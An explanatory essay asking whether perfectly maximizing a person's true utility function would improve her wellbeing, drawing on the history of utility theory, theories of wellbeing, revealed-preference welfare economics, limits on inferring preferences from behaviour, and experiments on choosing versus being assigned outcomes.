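# Would perfectly maximizing a person's true utility function make her better off?

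## Utility functions, revealed preferences and wellbeing

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes a person prefers or chooses. Economists use utility functions to predict what people will do, and often also to judge whether a change in prices or policy leaves people better off. Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for her. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) defines it as what is intrinsically good for someone, in contrast to things such as wealth, which are good only for what they bring. Much of welfare economics treats high utility as a sign of high wellbeing, though some people seem to have one without the other.

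In the fall of 1999, the anthropologist Natasha Schüll interviewed Mollie, a hotel reservations clerk in Las Vegas who played video poker. Schüll (2012) recounts in *Addiction by Design* that Mollie's short sessions had grown to last hours and then days. She spent whole paychecks in two-day binges and cashed in her life insurance to go on playing. She wanted to keep playing and stay in a "machine zone where nothing else matters," not to win a jackpot, and when she won she put the money back into the machine.

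At a trade meeting, Schüll heard gambling industry representatives discuss players' desire for "time-on-device" and the newer machines that provided it. Those machines pay out many small wins instead of a few large ones, according to MIT News' *Understanding gambling addiction*, which describes one player who found winning irritating because the payout interrupted her. In 1984, 30 percent of Las Vegas residents said machines were their preferred form of gambling. Ten years later 78 percent did, and the casinos rearranged their floors in response.

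Mollie may not have been better off for getting what she chose. Nobody had misled her about the odds, and Schüll told MIT News that she met "no real dupes" among the players. Mollie got the state she played for. But she called herself "weaker, less able to stop," and warned her eleven-year-old son that he might end up with a problem of his own.

Suppose a planner, an institution or an AI system (a "maximizer") found and pursued a person's true utility function without error and had no other aim, unlike a casino, which is trying to make money from her. Whether the maximizer would reliably improve her life depends first on what "utility" means, and the word's meaning has changed at least twice.

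### From pleasure to an index of preference

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, used "utility" in 1789 to mean a thing's tendency to produce pleasure or prevent pain. If pleasure is what makes a life go well, then more utility in Bentham's sense means a better life. *The New Science of Pleasure* (McFadden, 2013) lists four dimensions by which Bentham graded an experience: intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. Bentham and his successors made little effort to measure any of them. They relied on introspection to establish that utility existed and assumed that choice followed from it automatically, so the pursuit of happiness "explained everything, and predicted nothing," as McFadden puts it.

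The American economist Frank Taussig still wrote in this spirit in 1912, in a passage that McFadden quotes. Taussig granted that people often buy things that harm them in the end, but he held that economists must accept "the consumer as the final judge," because anyone who gives something up for an article proves that it has utility for him. Both statements fit Mollie rather well, but they can both be true only if "utility" had already come to mean what the buyer wants rather than what is good for him.

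By then, other economists had begun to make that change on purpose. Irving Fisher argued in 1892 that economists had no business building a theory of psychology, because whether pleasure, duty or fear lay behind a desire made no difference to the purchase. Vilfredo Pareto argued that since nobody could accurately measure amounts of pleasure, social scientists should confine themselves to ordinal comparisons, which record that a person ranks one thing above another but not by how much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains that earlier economists had held that a person prefers X to Y if and only if X yields her more utility. After Pareto, economists started from preferences and defined utility as a number that records them. John Hicks and Roy Allen, quoted in Hands's *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory* (2007), credited Pareto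 in 1934 with replacing measurable utility with "a scale of preferences".

In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice rather than as a state of mind. If Mimi picks x when she could have picked y, her choice reveals that she ranks x at least as high as y. Economists count her as consistent if she obeys the weak axiom of revealed preference, which requires that if she picks x from a set that also contains y, she never picks y but not x from any set that contains both. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman gives the proof that a chooser who satisfies the axiom across all such sets acts as if she were following a single ranking of the options.

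According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, Samuelson wanted to use revealed preference to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off. So an approach that removed feelings from economics was still meant to judge how well off a person was. Most economists did not follow Samuelson in defining preference as choice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that preferences are once again usually understood as mental rankings.

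John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put some quantity back in 1944, without bringing back pleasure. They considered preferences among gambles. If those preferences satisfy certain axioms, then numbers exist such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and then added up:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

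Suppose a woman prefers a beach holiday to a city holiday and a city holiday to staying home, and is indifferent between the city for certain and a coin toss between the beach and home. If the beach has utility 1 and home has utility 0, the city must have utility 0.5. The 1 and 0 are arbitrary, like the zero and unit of a temperature scale, but once they are set, her preferences among gambles determine every other number. Whether these numbers also measure amounts of wellbeing is a separate dispute.

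The older meaning of utility, the pleasure or satisfaction itself, never entirely disappeared. In 1997 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors revived it as "experienced utility." Kahneman calls the quantity that choices reveal "decision utility," as the blog essay *What is utility?* (2009) notes.

### What a representation theorem proves

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is a representation theorem: a proof that preferences of a certain form can take the form of numbers. The simplest such theorem leaves gambles out. It needs preferences to be complete, so that for any two options the person prefers one or is indifferent, and transitive, so that if she ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then she ranks x at least as high as z. (With infinitely many options it also needs a continuity condition.)

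Hausman explains the idea with a sheet of lined paper. Jill writes down her options, with the ones she prefers on higher lines and the ones between which she is indifferent on the same line. Completeness guarantees every option a line, and transitivity guarantees that no option needs two. Now she numbers the lines in any way she likes, provided that higher lines get higher numbers. The result is a utility function u, for which

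u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when Jill prefers x to y or is indifferent between them.

If her ranking has three lines, they can be numbered 3, 2, 1 or 900, 2, −5. The construction doesn't involve pleasure. Hausman writes that utility is not "anything substantive at all," and calling Jill a utility maximizer means only that she ranks no available option above the one she takes. The theorem also doesn't restrict what she ranks highly. Peter, another of Hausman's characters, prefers a side serving of mouse droppings to carrots. He still has a utility function if the rest of his preferences are consistent with that one, and so would a person who most wanted to suffer.

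The theorem does rule out circular preferences. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man with a device in his body that has settings from 0 to 1000, each slightly more painful than the one before. Once a week he may move up one setting for $10,000, and he may never move down. The extra pain is negligible each time, so he prefers to move up. Eventually he reaches a setting n at which he would gladly give back the whole fortune to return to 0. A utility function for him would need u(0) < u(1) < … < u(n) < u(0), which no numbers satisfy. Actual people probably have circular preferences too. Hausman would be surprised if experimenters could not find intransitive preferences in everybody, given a long enough series of choices. Speaking of a person's one true utility function therefore assumes that her preferences are not circular, or that there is an authoritative way to correct them.

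The word "utility" suggests more than the theorem establishes. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, advises economists and philosophers to stop using it for a person's good, because economists use it in two senses. When they value a policy, they write a formula such as W(u₁, u₂, … uₙ), in which each u stands for how well off somebody is. When they explain behavior, u stands for the value of a function that represents somebody's preferences. A person's preferences maximize her utility in the second sense by definition, but it would be a remarkable discovery that people prefer whatever is best for them. Broome suspects that the shared word has encouraged economists to assume this. The assumption might still be true, perhaps because a person's good consists in getting what she prefers, or because people form their preferences by working out what is good for them. Either claim needs an argument,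 though, and the theorem doesn't provide one. Kenneth Arrow, whom Broome quotes, wrote in 1951 that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result "has nothing to do with welfare considerations."

### Three families of theories of wellbeing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the words "good for" to distinguish a person's good from other kinds of value. Giving money to charity may be morally good, but whether it is good for the giver remains an open question. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted theories of what is good for a person into three families. Most philosophers have kept this division, though *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a more expansive one.

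Hedonism holds that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. It is appealing because it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who gets no enjoyment from it. In Bentham's version, only the intensity and duration of pleasures count. This oddly implies that a barely sentient oyster with one faint, constant pleasure would, if it lived long enough, have a better life than a flourishing human who lives to eighty. Some hedonists accept this, but John Stuart Mill answered that some pleasures are of higher quality than others. On any version of hedonism, a person's utility function is a guide to her wellbeing only so far as she prefers what is pleasant, and people do not always do so. Parfit recalls that Freud, near the end of his life, refused pain-killing drugs because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. Maximizing Freud's utility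 function would have meant withholding the drugs. A hedonist who counts only pleasantness would have to call that a loss to him, unless thinking clearly gave him enough pleasure to make up for it.

The preference-satisfaction theory, which Parfit calls desire-fulfilment, holds that a person is better off exactly to the extent that her preferences are satisfied. A preference counts as satisfied if what she prefers happens, even if she doesn't feel satisfied or never finds out. Parfit considers someone who strongly wants other people not to deceive him. If they deceive him and he never suspects it, his experience is the same as if they had been honest, but on this theory his life has gone worse. This family of theories is the closest to economics. If it is right, satisfying a person's preferences as fully as possible makes her as well off as possible. Well-known objections include cases of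 addiction similar to Mollie's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people defend the version that counts every preference, though several defend a refined one.

Objective list theories hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit suggests that the good things might include knowledge, developing one's abilities, and having children and being a good parent, and that the bad things might include being deceived, being manipulated, and losing liberty or dignity. Such a list could agree with preferences in every actual case, if anyone who knew the facts would want the good things and want to avoid the bad ones. Even then, a preference theorist would say that deception is bad for a person because she does not want it, while a list theorist would say that she does not want it because it is bad for her.

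Mollie's case looks different under each theory. A hedonist would ask how she felt during her hours in the zone and in the days after her paycheck was gone. A preference-satisfaction theorist would ask what she prefers, all things considered, which may not match what she does on a Friday night. An objective list theorist could point to her son and her savings without asking what she feels or prefers.

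### Four things a "correct" utility function could be

If somebody handed the maximizer a function and guaranteed that it was the correct one for Mollie, the guarantee could mean several things.

Calling a person's utility function "true" could mean that it correctly summarizes her choices, so that for any set of options it gives the highest number to whatever she would pick. This is Samuelson's notion, and social media ranking algorithms already pursue a rough version of it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) note in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that these algorithms typically optimize for users' revealed preferences, meaning clicks, shares and likes. On this reading, Mollie's function ranks more play above her life insurance. Giving her more play makes her better off if her choices track what is good for her, but a function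 that fits her choices perfectly is no evidence that they do.

A function could also be correct about the preferences behind her choices. Choices and preferences differ even for someone with an iron will, because choices also depend on beliefs. In Hausman's example, Romeo finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison. Eloping with her was in fact still an option, so a function that summarizes his choices ranks death above eloping, although he preferred to elope. Mollie's preference is harder to determine. "Less able to stop" suggests that she would rank stopping higher, but she may want the zone more than everything she loses by it. Even if the maximizer knows her ranking, inferring her wellbeing from it requires the preference-satisfaction theory or some other reason to think that she prefers what is good for her.

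On a third reading, the function captures her informed preferences, the ones she would have if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered an account of this kind, on which a man's good is what he would desire if he accurately foresaw and adequately imagined all the consequences of every course open to him. Sidgwick saw the appeal of an account that relies only on facts about actual or hypothetical desires and needs no judgment of value. Parfit points out that Sidgwick rejected it because what a person desires in full knowledge might still be irrational. Mollie already knows her odds, so more facts might not change what she wants.

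Finally, the function could represent wellbeing itself, with u(x) > u(y) exactly when x is better for her than y. Maximizing it would then make her better off by definition, but that doesn't tell anyone how to find the function. The maximizer would have to know which theory of wellbeing is true, and the goods in a life would have to fit into a single ranking. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon doubted that any theory would ever explain how to compare goods as different as success in one's aims and close personal relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that people do weigh such things, for instance when deciding whether to take a highly paid job far from their friends and family.

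Someone who holds the preference-satisfaction theory will answer yes for Mollie's preferences too, or for her informed preferences if they hold the refined version. But that answer depends on a contested theory of what is good for people and doesn't follow from the meaning of "utility function". The question is open for choices, preferences and informed preferences alike.

### What perfect maximization assumes

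Hausman writes that in the economists' model, a person's constraints, beliefs and preferences determine what she chooses. People can fail to get what they most prefer because of their constraints or because their beliefs are false. Jill prefers bread to a banana but can't buy bread because the shop has run out. Romeo would rather live with Juliet than die, but he kills himself because he wrongly believes she is dead.

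Perfect maximization removes both obstacles. The maximizer knows what each available action would lead to, or assigns the right probabilities where the world is uncertain, and it never mistakes a lower-ranked action for a higher one. It can also bring about the top-ranked outcome, even one the person could never have reached alone, so Jill gets her bread. No planner or AI system fits this description, but the idealization helps isolate why a person might end up worse off. Under a perfect maximizer, the cause cannot be a false belief, a miscalculation or a lack of means, so the ranking must have put something else above what was better for her.

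Players like Mollie use money to sit at the machine longer. A casino takes her paycheck and has to let her go home when the money is gone. A perfect maximizer of the utility function that summarizes her choices would have no reason to take her paycheck, and it could give her credit that never runs out.

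## What a person's choices show about her preferences and her wellbeing

A maximizer has to infer a person's utility function from evidence, and the most plentiful evidence is what she chooses. But some of her choices will be mistakes. For example, an American tourist in London might look left, see an empty road and step in front of a taxi coming from the right. A maximizer that assumed every choice reveals a preference would conclude that he would rather be hit by a taxi than wait a few seconds on the curb, so it would have no reason to pull him back.

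Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, report that American visitors to Britain suffer numerous injuries and deaths because they often look only to the left before stepping into the street, although traffic comes from the right. Nobody infers from this that the visitors want to be hit. Economists could exclude such mistakes and infer preferences from the remaining choices, but Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, warns that common definitions of a mistake are circular. Economists identify mistakes as choices that conflict with a person's true preferences, yet they infer those preferences from the choices that are not mistakes.

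### Which choices to trust

Bernheim tries to break the circle by separating judgments about outcomes from judgments about what leads to them. Suppose a woman must choose between two closed boxes, a red one holding apples and a yellow one holding pears. She misremembers and thinks the yellow box holds bananas. She likes bananas better than apples and apples better than pears, so she picks the yellow box and ends up with pears. Her mistake was about what the box held, not about which fruit she likes, just as the tourist was wrong about the road and not about how bad it is to be hit by a taxi. Bernheim thinks behavioral economics has found many mistakes about what choices lead to, but none in people's judgments of the outcomes themselves. An analyst who says someone likes a thing "too much" is only disagreeing with her about what makes a good life.

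Bernheim and Rangel's criterion relies on a similar idea of a mistake. They first drop the choices in which a person misperceived her options. To identify those choices, they allow outside evidence, such as a simple test showing that she ignored a crucial fact or her own statement that she misunderstood. In one of their examples, a man picks x when somebody describes the options aloud and y when part of the description is in writing. If an eye doctor certifies that he is blind, his choice of x is the better guide.

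They conclude from the remaining choices that x is better for her than y, written x P* y, if she never chooses y when x is available. In the tourist's case, the planner discards the choices he made while looking the wrong way. On every other occasion he notices the traffic and lets the taxi pass, so by this rule waiting is better for him than stepping out.

"Never" here covers every circumstance in which she might choose. Bernheim and Rangel describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options, and d is anything else about the occasion that may sway her but that the planner does not count as part of what she gets, such as the order of a list or a number somebody has just mentioned. The relation x P* y holds only if she would never pick y from a set that contains x, whatever d is.

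The criterion does not produce a circular ranking even when a person's choices are circular, provided the planner knows what she would choose from all the options together. Suppose she picks a over b, b over c and c over a, and picks a when all three are on offer. The criterion then ranks a above b and b above c, but it leaves a and c unranked because she has chosen each of them when the other was available. If the planner knew only her choices between pairs, the ranking would be circular. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any other criterion that never overrules her choices makes fewer distinctions than this one.

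A drawback of the criterion is that it leaves many pairs of options unranked. Suppose someone takes strawberry jam when there is only one other flavor on the table, but leaves with nothing when there are thirty. Taking nothing might be best for her, since she chose it from the largest selection, or the jam might be best, since she chose it when the decision was less overwhelming. The criterion does not rank the two. In Bernheim's example, the amount a person will accept for an object varies from $3 to $5 depending on how the question is framed. The planner can conclude only that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to her.

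Choices that change over time are even harder to interpret. A woman decides on Monday to go for a run on Tuesday, but on Tuesday she stays in bed. Some economists would trust Monday's choice because she made it at a distance from the temptation, and others would trust Tuesday's because only then could she feel what was at stake. Bernheim and Rangel point out that asking her which choice should count does not help. She would have to answer on Monday or earlier, also at a distance from the temptation, and the economists disagree about whether to trust judgments made that way.

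P* can't serve as a utility function because it leaves some options unranked against each other. A maximizer following P* would stop the tourist but would have no basis for deciding about the run. However, Bernheim and Rangel prove that their criterion approaches the ordinary utility ranking as a person's inconsistencies shrink, so the gaps in the ranking are small for someone who is nearly consistent.

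Mollie's case is more awkward. She knew the odds and what a night at the machine was like, so her play was an informed choice by Bernheim's test. But Bernheim and Rangel argued in 2004 that repeated use of an addictive substance makes the brain's system for forecasting rewards malfunction around cues associated with the substance. Choices made around those cues rest on badly processed information, so a planner should rely on choices made under other conditions, such as advance commitments. If video poker works on the brain as drugs do, the planner should disregard Mollie's choices on the casino floor and consider the ones she makes at home. That might not settle the question, since she presumably wasn't at a machine when she cashed in her life insurance.

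Bernheim and Rangel don't need to say what a person really wants. In their view "choices provide appropriate guidance because they are choices," whatever the reasons behind them. This makes their criterion usable, but it can't show that people choose what is good for them, because it defers to choice from the start. Bernheim later doubted that true preferences exist in the usual sense. He thinks people probably combine the many aspects of their experience into a single verdict only when they have to choose or answer a question. If so, there is no inner rational agent with a finished utility function for the maximizer to find.

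### Preferences and errors from behavior alone

The eye doctor and the knowledge test provide evidence from outside a person's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that watching her choices, even in a great many situations, is not enough to identify her errors.

Their subject is inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what somebody wants from what she does. In place of a utility function it uses a reward function, R, which gives a number to each action in each situation. The person's policy, π, specifies what she does in every situation. Between the two stands what Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner, p, which is however she gets from wanting things to doing things, with all her biases and blunders included. So

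p(R) = π.

If an observer knows a person's policy π perfectly, meaning what she would do in every situation, then watching her longer would reveal nothing new, and the observer only has to work out her reward function R. But π depends on both R and her planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy, so finding R is like having to name one of two numbers knowing only that they multiply to 12. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. For example, if p outputs π no matter which reward function it receives, then p(R) = π for every R, and every reward function fits everything the person does or ever would do.

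Someone acting on her behalf could make a large mistake. A policy's regret under a given reward function is the reward it forgoes compared with the best policy for that function. Whatever policy the observer follows, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under at least one reward function that fits all the evidence.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann applied this rule, measuring an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Some of the simplest explanations of what the tourist did are absurd. One is that he wants nothing, and his planner just has his behavior written into it. Another is that he is perfectly rational and wants, at each moment, to do exactly what he does, so he wanted to walk into the taxi. A third is that he always takes the action he likes least.

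The absurd explanations are about as short as an explanation can be. Running a planner on a reward function yields the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself, and each absurd one is the policy plus a few lines of code. A sensible explanation must also include the size of every bias. For example, it must account for why an irrelevant number seems to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are therefore more complex than absurd ones, but have not proved it. A formal definition of "sensible" would come close to solving the whole problem.

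Another of their results does not need the conjecture. Take the sensible explanation (p, R), whatever it is. Reverse the sign of every number in R, so that the person now wants the opposite. Then reverse the planner to match, so that it does with −R exactly what p did with R. The two reversals cancel like a double negative and her behavior stays the same. Since the new explanation costs only a couple of minus signs, it is about as simple as the old one. A preference for simple explanations therefore cannot separate what a person wants from its exact opposite, at least in any reasonable programming language. (It is always possible to invent a strange language in which the right answer happens to have the shortest name.)

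People make these judgments constantly and often agree. Any bystander can tell that the tourist did not want to be hit by the taxi. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that people cannot have learned these assumptions from watching behavior. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would let a program work out the rest.

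With a few assumptions, an observer can infer a person's preferences even from mistaken choices. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, imagine a woman who bets on coin flips. If she has seen no flips, she takes a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails over one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. After three heads in a row she switches to the second bet, and after three tails she makes the mirror-image mistake. If we assume only that she prefers more money to less and does not care about heads or tails for their own sake, she must believe that tails is due after a run of heads. Suppose that after three heads she is also offered bets that pay in fruit, and she takes four apples on heads and four oranges on tails over five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Since she expects tails, she thinks she is choosing four oranges over five apples, so she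 must like oranges better. An observer who assumed that she never errs might have to conclude that a run of heads makes her prefer less fruit.

Few people would dispute the assumption about money that makes this work, but people do dispute the assumptions needed to explain Mollie's choices. An observer who assumes that people care most about their savings and their children will infer that she makes many planning errors. Another, who assumes that experienced players know what they like, will infer that she has a strong taste for the zone. Both explanations can fit everything she does.

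### When nobody makes mistakes

Kőszegi and Rabin's main argument assumes that people choose without error. Even if a woman knows what each option would bring and always takes the one that leaves her best off, her choices do not reveal everything about her wellbeing, because how well off she is may depend partly on what else she could have chosen.

Call the set of options open to her a menu, X. Let c(X) be the option she picks, and let h(x|X) be how well off she is if she picks x from that menu. Economists who infer wellbeing from choices usually make two assumptions:

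- Rationality: from every menu X, she picks the x with the highest h(x|X).
- Menu independence: h(x|X) = h(x|Y) whenever x is on both menus.

Assuming that she is rational in this sense is a large concession, because it includes the claim that she chooses what is best for her, which Mollie's case puts in doubt. Kőszegi and Rabin make this assumption to show that something is still missing even then.

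If both assumptions hold, the usual inference is valid. If she picks x from {x, y}, rationality implies that h(x|{x, y}) > h(y|{x, y}). Menu independence then implies that h(x|{x}) > h(y|{y}), so she is better off if the planner hands her x than if he hands her y. Without menu independence, he knows only how the options compare when she can choose between them.

Kőszegi and Rabin make the point with a deliberately extreme example. A woman can have cake or a painful early death, and her wellbeing has this pattern:

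h(death|{death}) > h(cake|{cake, death}) > h(death|{cake, death}).

Suppose a person chooses cake over death whenever she can, yet is best off when death is unavoidable. Asking her to choose between the menus {death} and {cake, death} wouldn't reveal this, because having that choice puts cake within her reach, and she wants cake whenever she can get it. Obviously no real person is like this, but we know that from common sense about death, since nothing in her choices rules it out.

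The general result is that for any pattern of choices, and any menu you care to name, some account of her wellbeing fits all the choices and makes that menu the best one for her to face. "Once stated, it is trivial," Kőszegi and Rabin write. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, give a short proof. Suppose that a utility function U(X, x), which depends on the menu as well as the option, predicts everything she chooses. Now add any function W of the menu alone:

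Ũ(X, x) = U(X, x) + W(X).

Within a given menu, W(X) adds the same amount to every option, so the option that came out on top still does. U and Ũ predict identical choices from every menu. But they can disagree completely about which menu she is better off with. If a policy replaces menu X″ with menu X′, and she picks x′ from the one and x″ from the other, then

Ũ(X′, x′) − Ũ(X″, x″) = U(X′, x′) − U(X″, x″) + W(X′) − W(X″).

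Since W can be any function, the difference can be any number. In the cake example, let U be 10 for cake and 0 for death on every menu, and let W be 100 when death is the only option and 0 otherwise. U alone describes an ordinary person. Adding W gives 100 for unavoidable death, 10 for cake, and 0 for choosing death over cake, but she still chooses cake whenever it is on the menu.

More ordinary people can have preferences like this too. Someone who eats candy whenever it is in the house might be better off if the house held only apples, because then she would neither eat candy nor be tempted by it. If she threw the candy out, her choices would reveal the problem. But Kőszegi and Rabin point out that she might feel weak and humiliated at having to restrain herself this way, and so never do it, even though she would be happier if someone else had thrown the candy out. Similarly, Mollie could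 be better off in a town without video poker but never choose to move to one.

Envy is similar. In experiments by Charness and Rabin, most people chose $11 for themselves and $25 for a stranger over $10 each. They may dislike coming out behind but dislike even more taking $15 from somebody who had done them no harm. If so, they would be better off if the experimenter just gave everyone $10, even though their choice suggests they hardly mind coming out behind. Rabin and Kőszegi say the earlier work had no good reason to implicitly trust these choices over surveys in which people reported being less satisfied when the other side got more.

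### Norma and the choice between menus

Bernheim and colleagues call the general difficulty the Non-Comparability Problem. A person who chooses for herself gets both the outcome and the experience of having chosen it. If a planner chooses the same outcome for her, that experience is missing or different. Her own choices are therefore evidence about a combination of outcome and experience that the planner can't provide.

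Their main example, taken from Kőszegi and Rabin, is a woman called Norma who has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She is selfish, but she can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing. So she always splits the money equally, while fervently wishing that somebody else would make the decision and give her all of it.

In a numerical example, Norma can keep $10 or split it evenly with someone else. Each dollar she gets adds 1 to her wellbeing, but the guilt of keeping everything when she could have shared takes away 8. She splits the money because that gives her a wellbeing of 5, while keeping it all would give her 10 − 8 = 2. If a stranger gives her the whole $10 and she has no say in it, she feels no guilt and her wellbeing is 10. A second woman who loves equality would make the same split but be miserable with the stranger's $10, so an observer couldn't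 distinguish the two women by their choices.

Asking Norma whether she would hand the decision to someone certain to give her everything would not show whether she would be better off without the option to share. Because she could refuse and share, delegating would leave her just as responsible for her friend getting nothing. Delegating is therefore worth 2 to her, so she declines and splits the money as before. A planner who took this as evidence would conclude that removing her opportunity to share would hurt her, when it would double her wellbeing.

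Economists have often relied on choices between menus. If somebody is indifferent between receiving $2 for nothing and doing a task that reliably pays $3 but involves a decision, they infer that making the decision costs her $1. This works if people have feelings only about the last step of choosing. Bernheim and colleagues see little psychological basis for that assumption. A person may choose a cuisine, then a restaurant, then a dish, and if choosing the dish can give her pleasure or regret, so can choosing the restaurant. They write her utility as the value of the outcome itself, u(x), plus a separate term for her feelings at each stage, which is zero at any stage where she has no real choice. They prove that no amount of data on choices at all these stages can determine u, because any change in u can be offset by a change in the feelings that leaves every choice the same. An economist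 can assume that the feelings are zero at the highest stage, but cannot test the assumption with choices up to that stage.

### The same money, chosen or assigned

Bernheim and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether real people resemble Norma. They recruited participants in August and September 2021 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They dropped 60 of the 2,800 who finished, mostly because of failed attention checks or technical errors. The main analysis in the 2025 revision of their paper covers 2,365 people.

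Each participant made seven choices about dividing money with a stranger. In the first, the options were $2 for the participant and 50 cents for the partner, or $4 and nothing. In the last, they were $2 each, or $2.50 and nothing, so sharing cost the participant less and gave the partner more. The proportion who took the more equal option rose from 32 percent in the first choice to 83 percent in the last. Participants also saw the same allocations chosen by a computer. In the main version, nobody mentioned any alternatives, and if the allocation counted for real money, the partner learned that the participant was not responsible for it.

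After each decision, the participants rated seven feelings from 1 to 5, for both the option they took and the one they turned down. Two of the feelings were broad, happiness and overall satisfaction, and five were more specific: pride, guilt, fairness, unfairness and financial satisfaction. Bernheim and colleagues used the choices to estimate how much weight people gave to each feeling, then applied those weights to the feelings people reported when the computer chose. To convert the totals to dollars, they measured how much the total rose for each extra dollar the computer gave a participant whose partner got nothing.

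People were better off when the computer chose. An unequal allocation was worth $1.03 more on average if the computer picked it than if the participant did (95 percent confidence interval $0.88 to $1.19), which is a large effect of guilt for payoffs of $2.50 to $4. The more equal allocations were also worth more when the computer picked them, by $0.37 ($0.24 to $0.50). This is more surprising, because people who share do feel proud of it and might be expected to prefer making that choice themselves. Part of the explanation seems to be that participants who chose for themselves also knew what they had given up. In a version where they could see which option the computer had passed over, the gap shrank to a statistically insignificant $0.17 for equal allocations but was still $0.76 for unequal ones.

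Making a choice oneself reduces wellbeing more when the choice is selfish, so choices exaggerate how much people gain from equality. The advantage of the more equal allocation over the less equal one was $0.80 greater when participants chose than when the computer did. A planner who relied on their choices would overstate the share of people better off with the equal allocation by 7 percent to more than 15 percent, depending on the menu.

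About half the participants could also leave some of the games for a fixed payment, without the partner knowing there had been anything to share. Many left even when the payment was smaller than what they could have had by staying and keeping everything. The usual method would treat the smallest payment that would get people to leave as the value of playing. But people also felt bad about leaving, and having an exit made the other options less enjoyable. In a game with a choice between $2 each and $4 for oneself, decisions to stay or leave implied that playing was worth $4.11, while the feelings reported by people who had to play implied a value of $5.01. The gap was the same size in a second game and negligible in a third.

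The dollar figures depend on people's reports of their own feelings. Bernheim and colleagues did check that the results did not come from asking about feelings after the choice, and the weights they estimated in one kind of game predicted choices in the other. But an experiment about sharing a few dollars with a stranger cannot show how common people like Norma are when the stakes are a job or a house.

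### Acting in a person's place

A maximizer that had correctly summarized Norma's choices would split the $10 equally on her behalf, as she would have done, although she would be better off with all of it. Her friend would not be, but the maximizer's only aim is to maximize Norma's utility. The equal split is a mistake because Norma would feel no guilt about getting all the money if the maximizer made the choice, so splitting it gives her less money without sparing her any guilt.

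Surveys by Bernheim and colleagues in March 2025 suggest that whether people are glad to have a decision made for them depends on the decision, so the experiment's result may not hold generally. The researchers asked 482 people about raising the penalty for early withdrawals from retirement savings from 10 to 30 percent, to help savers control themselves. Of these, 44.0 percent thought the higher penalty would make them better off if they chose it themselves, but only 19.3 percent thought so if the government imposed it. Respondents expected to feel much more anger and irritation, and less pride and dignity, if the same penalty was mandatory. A maximizer that correctly predicted that someone would sign up for the penalty, and signed her up itself, might leave her worse off than if it had done nothing.

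People might gladly give away other decisions. In another of the surveys, 79.5 percent of the 468 respondents thought their finances would turn out better if they spent more time planning them, and the figures for health and careers were similar. Between 45 and 49 percent of those people gave stress, feeling overwhelmed or a dislike of the complexity as a reason for not doing so. Suppose a demanding financial plan would serve a woman better than a simple one, but working it out would cause her weeks of worry. She may be right to choose the simple plan. If a maximizer could work out the demanding plan for her, that plan would be better for her, but relying on her own choice would lead the maximizer to the simple one.

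So a maximizer can't correct for the problem with a blanket rule to decide for people or to let them decide. Bernheim and Rangel saw this difficulty in 2008. A planner who has to give someone a red or green car can sensibly ask which she would choose, because the color is the same whoever chooses. Where the act of choosing matters, having the planner choose changes what she gets. They conclude that a planner who wants guidance from her choices has to leave the act of choosing out of his description of the options. That is harmless for cars, but it leaves out Norma's entire reason for sharing.

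Kőszegi and Rabin think that most cases are more like the cars. They consider revealed preference a powerful tool and write that the extra assumptions it needs are often "too minimal and reasonable, to fret much about." They want economists to admit that they are making these assumptions, and to worry only where there is a specific reason for doubt. That seems right for Jill and her bread. But their list of doubtful cases includes sharing, envy, temptation and the wish to know bad news about one's health, and the surveys add retirement and career planning. Many of the decisions a powerful maximizer could most usefully take over are of this kind.

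### Adding reported feelings to choices

As a remedy, Bernheim and colleagues propose the same method that produced the dollar figures. A person's reported feelings can show the difference between choosing something and receiving it, which her choices cannot. Her choices show how much each feeling matters to her, even if she can't report that herself.

Bernheim and colleagues use the example of a man called Norman to explain why asking people how happy they are would not be enough. On a scale where higher is better, Norman is at 3 for hunger and 6 for fatigue, and nothing else affects him. He rates his happiness at 4 and his satisfaction at 5, because the word "happy" leads him to give hunger twice the weight of fatigue, while "satisfied" leads him to give it half the weight. There is no particular reason to think either word leads him to the correct weights. In the sharing experiment, guilt,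 unfairness and financial satisfaction helped to predict what people chose even after the researchers took happiness and overall satisfaction into account. This fits with surveys that find people do not choose only what they expect to make them happiest.

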